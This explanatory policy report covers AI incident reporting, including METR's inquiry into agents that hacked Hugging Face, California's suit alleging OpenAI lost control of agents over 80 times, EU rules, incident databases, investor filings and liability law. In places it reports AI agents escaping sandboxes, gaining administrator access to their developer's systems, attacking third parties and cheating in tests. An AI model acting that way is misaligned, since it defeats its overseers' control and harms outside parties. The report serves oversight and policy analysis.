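Since no law required a detailed account, OpenAI decided what the outside researchers could examine. It limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which covered the attack and some of the activity leading up to it. The company excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its investigation, and its remediation plans.

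Within those limits, the researchers had substantial access. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the message board. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

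Arnold and Llerena had published a list of questions that an inquiry should answer, and METR's report covers only some of them. It explains the pressures on the agents and how they reasoned, but not how OpenAI detected the breach, whether its safeguards were adequate or whether earlier incidents should have warned it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May, more than a month before the window opened. The report is much more useful for understanding why models misbehave than for judging whether the company was careless, which the Uber investigators could examine by asking who had switched off the brake.

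METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents affected its judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would not depend on an invitation, and so would not have this reason to be gentle.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does have such powers. He opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI had recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

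These are only the state's allegations, and "lost control" could cover anything from a trivial escape to an incident as serious as the Hugging Face one. Even so, 80 incidents is far more than the handful the public had heard about, and the state got the number through an investigation that began only because one attack became famous. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" it knows about. Subpoenas can reach facts that a narrow reporting law misses, but they are slow, and officials have to know roughly what to ask for.

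### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed, by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI defining these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

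This wording is much broader than the current law because the word "could" means that nobody has to get hurt first, and because OpenAI explicitly included models still in training or testing. But it is also narrow, because it describes almost exactly what had just happened to Hugging Face. The table applies this wording, and a broader rule that would cover any serious failure of a safeguard, to four incidents involving OpenAI's models.

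| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's wording | Any serious safeguard failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hack Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | Only with deception and greater catastrophic risk | No, because there is no third party | Yes |
| A pre-release model leaves its sandbox and posts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Only with deception and greater catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless it broke into something | Yes |
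| Agents hijack a German website | No, according to Mission Local | Only if they could expose confidential information | Yes |

The second row is the most troubling because agents with administrator access to their developer's systems are much closer to most people's idea of losing control than agents that deface a website. OpenAI did ask separately for stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security, but officials wouldn't necessarily learn when that security had failed. OpenAI's main request was for monitoring, which a company can also do closely without telling the government what it finds.

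Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The Next Web also cites a more cynical reading by the journalist Pranav Dixit, in which OpenAI advertises that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. This reading repeats the exaggeration charge, which fits the publicity better than the proposal, because the proposal would put a burdensome legal duty on OpenAI itself.

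The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have become law since. A November report on putting SB 53 into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as work for California to do.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. It defines a *serious incident* as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A serious injury to one patient qualifies, without proof that the developer lost control of the model. Property damage only has to be serious, whereas California's catastrophic threshold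 is $1 billion.

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, have a separate duty to report to national authorities.

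The Act's definition still depends on an outcome, so it would miss many escapes that did no serious harm. The code of practice for general-purpose models covers some of these. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside system. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description far better than California's four kinds of reportable incident. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, and the attack came out of a test that included an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that the duty didn't apply, though the argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU.

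American officials might one day learn about an American company's failures from the EU. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They find it odd that some American state laws limit what the state may share from companies' assessments of their internal models.

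### Reporting before anyone has proved the cause

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the current laws require the results of an investigation before it has started. To know whether it must report an incident, a company has to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has gone up, which are questions officials would want the report to help answer.

Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but an incident would no longer have to involve either. The theft of a model would count even if nobody had been hurt. They argue that because the reports are brief, a law can require them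 for a wide range of events and keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

This would also make the reporting duty depend less on a company's choice of words. Engineers can disagree for weeks about whether an agent "deceived" anyone, but they can usually agree much sooner that it was on the internet when it was meant to have no access. Anthropic, for example, found its first three incidents within a day but took weeks to conclude that the models' behaviour was misaligned.

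"Unexpected" is also a vague word, and a company could claim that it had expected everything. One answer is to look at what the company did next, which is harder to dispute. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after the attack. If an incident is serious enough to make a developer stop training, change its safeguards or call in outside investigators, it is probably serious enough for a one-page notice to the state. But a company might then hesitate to stop training, so a law would also need triggers that don't depend on the company's response.

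METR has similarly proposed that companies themselves systematically log cases of misbehaviour and look for the root causes of the most serious ones, The Decoder reports. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A log kept as events happen would also give an investigator with a subpoena a specific record to request.

A list of reportable events would have to change over time, because once officials understand a type of failure and companies have a reliable defence against it, further reports of it add little information. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to have limited power to revise the list without waiting for a new law. Under SB 53, neither Cal OES nor the attorney general has general authority to rewrite the definition of an incident.

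### Volume, secrecy and looking less hard

The first problem with a wider trigger is the number of reports. In Gray Swan's tests, even the model that cheated least did so in 0.8% of runs. At that rate, one experiment with 20,000 agents would produce 160 cases of cheating, nearly all of them harmless. An agency that received a separate report for each case would soon stop reading them.

Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and fast notices for the few that need an immediate response. During an emergency, a company could send a brief notice and supply the details later. California already has a channel that could carry the periodic reports. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial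 Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But these summaries cover what a company thinks might go wrong, so they are a poor substitute for a count of actual incidents.

Deciding how much to keep secret is harder. A detailed report on how agents escaped could help an attacker, and companies will write less if they expect competitors to read it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and Cal OES only has to publish anonymised totals, once a year from January 2027. If companies and officials keep reading the definition as narrowly as Snow did, the first of these annual reports may contain very little. Too much secrecy can also prevent useful outside analysis. Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from academics, rival companies' employees and online sceptics, who could contribute only because the facts were public.

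The most serious worry is that a duty to report what a company finds can give it a reason to look less hard. California's 15-day deadline runs from the moment a developer *discovers* an incident, so it never begins for a company that never searches its records. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and members of Congress then questioned it about them. A less careful company would have had nothing to disclose, and in July 2026 it would have looked safer. KQED also noted at the time that other developers might have had such incidents without reporting any. Meta disclosed similar break-ins days later.

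Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the tests themselves, so that a company can't avoid reporting by skipping them. They also suggest letting companies pool their reports anonymously, which would protect the ones that search most thoroughly. OpenAI's proposal is stronger here than its narrow wording suggests, because a legal duty to monitor models in training would make it much harder for a company not to know about incidents. OpenAI says it found out about the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face told it.

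However, monitoring costs far more than filling in a form, and OpenAI says its stricter safeguards have delayed its research. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warning that such duties could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals. Kimura also thought the protections might still be needed. OpenAI itself had raised the concern about small companies a year earlier, while arguing for fewer state rules.

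The objection is weaker against a requirement only to report incidents. SB 53's incident rules already apply to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, and a company that can pay for $10^{26}$ operations has the staff to write a one-page report about an agent that escaped.

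## What do incident databases record that company documents leave out?

Companies have to tell governments about very few AI failures, so most of the public record comes from outsiders who collect news reports. The three main collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Their records usually identify the victims, whom companies often leave out of their own documents even when they mention the danger.

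### How an event becomes a record

The AIID relies on people to send in articles, and most contributors do so after happening to read about an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Editors group the articles by event, and had recorded 1,460 incidents by mid-2026.

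*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets the editors' rules, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An entry requires neither proof of fault nor a choice between misuse and failure, which the guide treats as overlapping ways of looking at an event. The deletion of the clinic's records would therefore get one entry whatever the vendor called it, if somebody made it public.

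The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says it covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that it draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. This produces far more entries than the AIID has. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed a year later is likely to appear as a new event.

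The OECD separates incidents from hazards by whether harm occurred. An *incident* directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. The AIID counts some near misses as incidents, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot going out of control qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

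Under this rule, the AIID could list the clinic case if a passing technician had shut the system down in time. It probably wouldn't list the case if the confirmation prompt had worked and the receptionist had clicked "cancel", even though the model would have behaved just as badly in both cases.

The AIID also keeps a separate class of "issues" for dangers that haven't yet produced an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) that these had accumulated in the review queue because they didn't meet the definition of an incident. Forecasts, failed benchmark tests and demonstrations of security flaws normally stay out of the incident list.

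Researchers often compare records from different databases using the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles risks from published frameworks. One set records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. The other sorts harms into seven domains and 24 narrower types, such as discrimination, fraud and lack of robustness. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AIID hosts several such schemes, but that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

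### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their *material* risks in public filings, and can be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used these filings to check which AI harms companies had warned about.

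After the OECD's hazards were removed and duplicates merged, the three databases contained 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. The dataset also includes 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Most incidents were excluded because no SEC-registered company was involved. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after the event.

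Allmendinger and colleagues assigned each incident, and each passage in the filings that warned of an AI harm, to one of the 24 MIT risk types. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company's next regular filing named the same type of risk, or if the company reported the incident itself. Language models did most of the sorting. A human checked 100 incidents and 100 passages and agreed closely with the main model. Cohen's $\kappa$ was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

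In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about harmful AI content, so the incident matches that warning and counts as disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet gave no warning that matched this incident, before or afterwards.

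Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. Companies had named the risk type for 67% of *system failures*, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or is open to attack. They had named it for only 2% of *social system harms*, which damage public information, democracy or the distribution of power. These categories roughly match malfunctions and society-wide risk in the International AI Safety Report, though neither measures catastrophe.

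| Kind of harm | Share undisclosed, earlier | Share undisclosed, later |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

A few unusual companies could have produced this gap, so Allmendinger and colleagues also compared different harms within the same company. Alphabet had already warned of the type of risk involved in 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 61% and 4% for Meta, and 60% and 0% for Microsoft. Across the 13 companies with both kinds of incident, the gap was 52 percentage points, close to the 61 points for all companies. Amazon and Apple rarely warned of either kind beforehand.

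Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After another 23, they revised a warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

### General warnings and the size of the gap

The share of system failures that went undisclosed fell from 61% to 19%, which looks like a large improvement in candour. All 36 disclosed failures from 2016 to 2019 involved Tesla, which had long warned investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance features. In 2024–26 there were 307 disclosed failures, more than half of them Alphabet's.

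Many of the newer warnings are very broad, however. A warning that AI may produce "harmful content, inaccuracies" can cover hundreds of different failures. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 disclosed incidents against the passages that had supposedly covered them. One of their two model coders classified 46 passages as describing the harm for the same kind of system, 43 as describing it only in general terms or for another system, and five as not describing it at all. Only five of Alphabet's 27 incidents had a specific passage.

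Companies also weren't mainly responding to their own mistakes. Only 6% of new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Most companies added their warnings in the years after ChatGPT's release, and 27% of all new disclosures came in the first quarter of 2024. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose that risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it, and their warnings became less useful for predicting later breaches.

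The 2% figure for social system harms also depends on how finely the researchers divide risks. With the seven broad MIT domains instead of the 24 types, the undisclosed share of these harms falls from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stays at 33%. If any warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure, the undisclosed shares are 33% for social system harms and 20% for system failures. Allmendinger and colleagues reasonably defend the finer categories because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers doesn't cover newspapers losing their readers. Social system harms go undisclosed more often than system failures at every level, but the size of the gap depends partly on the categories.

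### Risks to investors or deliberate framing?

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to the purpose of the filings. Securities law requires companies to disclose the risks their investors face, so a harm to other people belongs in a filing only if it could cost the company money. Someone whose privacy a company has violated may be able to complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. But when a search engine weakens a country's independent press, the harm is spread over the whole public, and hardly anyone has a claim against the company.

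Company filings disclosed 383 incidents classified in the MIT domain for AI safety, failures and limitations. In 245 of them, the relevant passages named only the company as the victim, through lawsuits, fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. The most consistent difference between the filings and the incident databases is that the databases have a field for the people harmed.

The explanation fits some results badly. Companies didn't disclose the relevant type of risk in 42% of fraud cases, even though fraud should be a financial concern. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the victims of a scam usually bear the loss, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Amazon and Apple seldom disclosed even failures that harmed the companies themselves, perhaps because one incident is tiny compared with their revenue. The study didn't measure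 what any incident cost, so some omitted harms may have been material.

Lawyers who answered the SEC's question honestly could produce this gap without trying to make social harm look minor. A company set on hiding its failures would also have a strong motive to leave out faulty products, yet the filings cover those best. Deliberate framing could still have influenced how companies worded their warnings, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the legal standard. Allmendinger and colleagues contrast the filings, where Alphabet described AI's risks mainly as risks to its business, with the company's AI principles, which promised that its AI would "be socially beneficial".

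Severe misuse also appears in the filings. At the end of 2022, one company disclosed the risk type that covers cyberattacks and weapons. By the third quarter of 2026, 45% of the companies did. Much of the rise may reflect ordinary worries about hackers with AI tools, since the category doesn't separate those from worries about weapons of mass destruction.

The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, whose frameworks and incidents provide much of the evidence on catastrophic risk, because they were private companies during the period studied. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The results therefore describe what large listed companies told investors, and may not apply to the developers with the most detailed catastrophic risk policies.

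### What developers list and what researchers list

Developers write *model cards* for a different audience. These are short documents that tell users what a model does and where it fails. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 of them from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the standard template. The researchers extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest and compared them with 967 risks from the academic and industry frameworks in the MIT repository and with 869 incidents in the AIID.

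| Type of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of recorded incidents) and technical limits and failures (37%, compared with 24%). Rao and colleagues conclude that developers notice the problems that appear while they build and test a model, and that neither developers nor researchers pay enough attention to fraud and manipulation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of recorded incidents.

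The percentages for developers are less reliable than they look. The comparison includes duplicates, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so a paragraph that thousands of people pasted counts thousands of times. Most of the models came from a diverse community of developers rather than the few companies with safety frameworks. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks have the opposite emphasis, since misuse is central to both.

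That contrast makes it hard to attribute the omissions to one industry-wide way of talking about risk. An engineer writing for users lists technical faults, a lawyer writing for investors lists threats to revenue, and a safety team writing for regulators lists weapons and cyberattacks. Each document can be accurate and still omit a harm that none of its intended readers asked about. The Turkish news sites' loss of traffic, for example, was neither a fault in the search engine nor a severe risk under Google's safety framework.

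### Harms that journalists don't see

Incident databases record only some AI harms, so they can't serve as a complete count against which to judge company documents. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm and recognise that AI contributed to it. A record must survive and reach someone willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. These losses compound, so if each of six filters let through half of the harms that reached it, fewer than 2% of all harms would end up in the database.

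Incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker, especially if a well-known chatbot caused it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has named the problem. Social system harms are similarly diffuse, so the databases probably undercount the same harms that companies leave out of their filings.

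Incident databases may greatly undercount chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, of which six described individual people. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

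Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the true number of such conversations. They started with OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to the estimated number of Americans who use any chatbot, then multiplied the result by the share of unsatisfactory replies in OpenAI's tests.

| Year | Conversations about suicide or self-harm | With an unsatisfactory reply | Share |
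|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 4 million | about 2.4 million | 60% |
| 2025 | about 12 million | about 4 million | 33% |

The estimates of millions of bad replies are rough and may be too high, because OpenAI's test used deliberately difficult conversations. They also don't imply millions of unreported deaths and injuries, which are the harms the press mostly covers. But they show why incident counts can mislead about a trend. The number of AIID entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of bad replies rose by about two thirds, while the chance that any one conversation went wrong fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the database would conclude that talking to chatbots had become more dangerous. However, the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was growing while each use became safer.

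The estimate was possible only because OpenAI had published figures that no journalist could have collected. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers hold the activity logs and know which tools their systems can use, while public databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. Company monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

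### Near misses and empty categories

Older industries learn a lot from events that almost caused harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and that banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI.

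The OECD's hazards are a poor record of near misses. They include many events that came nowhere near causing harm, and omit any near miss that stayed out of the news. For example, until Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, the databases had no article about them to collect. A model's attempt to escape a properly sealed test would be even less visible. If the developer published the attempt, the AIID would probably class it as an issue, because a built-in safeguard had worked.

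This matters most for loss of control. Rao and colleagues found that AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values made up less than 1% of recorded incidents. Their data ended in January 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, and the few earlier cases would mostly have occurred in tests, which the AIID normally excludes. The low figure therefore reflects which incidents the editors include as well as how often the behaviour happens. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn researchers that a lack of records is no evidence that a country or sector has had no incidents.

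For outright catastrophe, even a perfect database would provide little reassurance. If a disaster has the same chance $p$ of happening each year, the probability of seeing none in $n$ years is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the chance of a disaster were 5% each year, which almost anyone would find intolerable, ten years would still pass without one about 60% of the time. A database that records no disasters in ten years is therefore compatible with either a very serious risk or a negligible one. AI systems have also changed so much since 2016 that we can learn almost nothing about the models now in use from the early records.

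## How does the label affect who pays for the harm?

Large listed companies mostly warn investors about AI harms that could cost them money. Whether a harm does so depends largely on who can sue and what they have to prove. An injured person has to fit the events into a legal claim, and the company can respond by describing the same events differently. The label "misuse" is especially useful to a defendant because it can shift the cost from the company that made a product to the person who used it.

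### What an injured person has to prove

American lawsuits over AI systems mostly rely on claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm. American judges sometimes treat reasonable care as a calculation, in which a company is careless if it skips a precaution when

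$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

Suppose a reliable confirmation prompt would have cost the clinic's software vendor $20,000, and leaving it out created a 2% chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $40,000, so a careful vendor would have built the prompt.

Claims about a *defective design* usually fall under *strict liability*, which means the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits.

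In a *failure to warn* claim, the claimant argues that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. In Florida, the claim fails if the claimant didn't read the warning label or already knew about the danger. California allows strict liability for a missing warning only if the best science of the time could have revealed the danger.

A company's knowledge therefore matters a great deal in a negligence claim, and much less in a strict liability claim about a defective design.

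### OpenAI's misuse defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Lawyers plead both so that a client who can't prove negligence may still win by proving that the product was defective.

That November, OpenAI responded that any harm was due at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", and that he had broken its terms of service, according to Futurism. It also denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years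 before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

OpenAI wrote the terms that determine whether a use was "unauthorized", but whether it was "unforeseeable" is a factual question, and OpenAI's own figures make that claim harder to defend. The month before it filed its answer, the company published an estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because this was months after Adam's death, the estimate is only weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen in time to help him. The family relies more on what the company could already do. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes their allegation that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used this technology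 to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

A company's answer to a lawsuit is also a poor guide to how it classifies a problem internally, because defence lawyers routinely list every argument that might work. OpenAI announced new parental controls after the family sued but before its lawyers blamed misuse. The controls let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress. Bad publicity may have prompted those changes.

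No court has yet decided whether the misuse defence works in this case. California coordinated it with other ChatGPT cases in February 2026, twelve in all, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. In August, the judge approved a leadership team for the claimants' lawyers. The families were still pursuing their cases on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

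### Defective design or harmful words?

The best-known American ruling on chatbots as products concerns Character.AI, an app on which users talk to simulated characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed.

The defendants had argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained about both the app's content (the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide) and its design (the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters'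 human mannerisms).

The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This test favors claimants because a lawyer can trace almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot to some design decision. It also gives claimants a reason to attribute a harm to a missing safeguard instead of a bad answer. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, interprets the ruling as applying to chatbots an approach courts had already used for social media.

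The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true. She also declined to rule definitively on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give claimants false hope. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a jury won't decide in this case whether the app was defective.

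### The EU's new rules for defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will soon settle part of this argument. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. It doesn't count information as a product, so European judges may still have to distinguish a chatbot's design from its words.

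The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Rules from 1985 still cover earlier products. But a product counts as newly placed on the market if an update or an AI system's continued learning changes it substantially. That could matter in cases like the one in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), where the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

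The EU's rules weaken three of the usual descriptions of harm:

- **Side effects.** A company can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product".
- **Misuse.** Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration or a child behaving as children do.
- **Unexpected behaviour.** A manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that this behaviour causes.

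This guidance is mostly in the directive's introductory text, which helps judges interpret the binding articles but doesn't create duties by itself. How much protection it gives will depend on how courts rule in the first cases.

Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But judges must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

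Manufacturers also have a *state-of-the-art defence*. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. EU countries may remove this defence for particular types of product.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims, including many about discrimination, therefore still depend heavily on national law.

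### Who pays for the clinic's mistake?

Suppose a doctor can't see a patient's allergy record on the Monday after the clinic's AI agent deleted 9,000 patient records. The doctor prescribes the wrong antibiotic, and the patient ends up in hospital. The patient could sue the clinic that deployed the agent, the vendor that built it or the AI company that developed the underlying model. Each of the three would prefer a different description of what happened.

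| Description | American negligence claim | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Bug: the confirmation step failed | The vendor probably pays | The vendor pays, and the judge presumes a defect if the malfunction was obvious |
| Misuse: the receptionist gave a forbidden order | The clinic probably pays, and the vendor may share the bill if such orders were foreseeable | The vendor still owes the patient full compensation if the agent was defective |
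| Unforeseeable behaviour: nobody could have expected the model to delete current patients' records | The vendor and the model company may owe nothing | The vendor, and perhaps the model company, pay unless they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect |

The patient is worst off if the harm is called "unforeseeable", because calling it "misuse" at least identifies someone else who might pay. The "unforeseeable" label would be hard to defend in this case, since vague orders are common in offices and testing in a simulated office would probably have revealed the model's tendency before release. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

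In Europe, the patient could seek full compensation from either the vendor or the model company if both supplied something defective. The model company could avoid liability by proving that the problem came from the vendor's design, such as its faulty confirmation step. The labels "bug" and "misalignment" would matter mainly when the two companies argued over how to divide the compensation between them. Neither company could use its terms of service to limit what it owes the patient.

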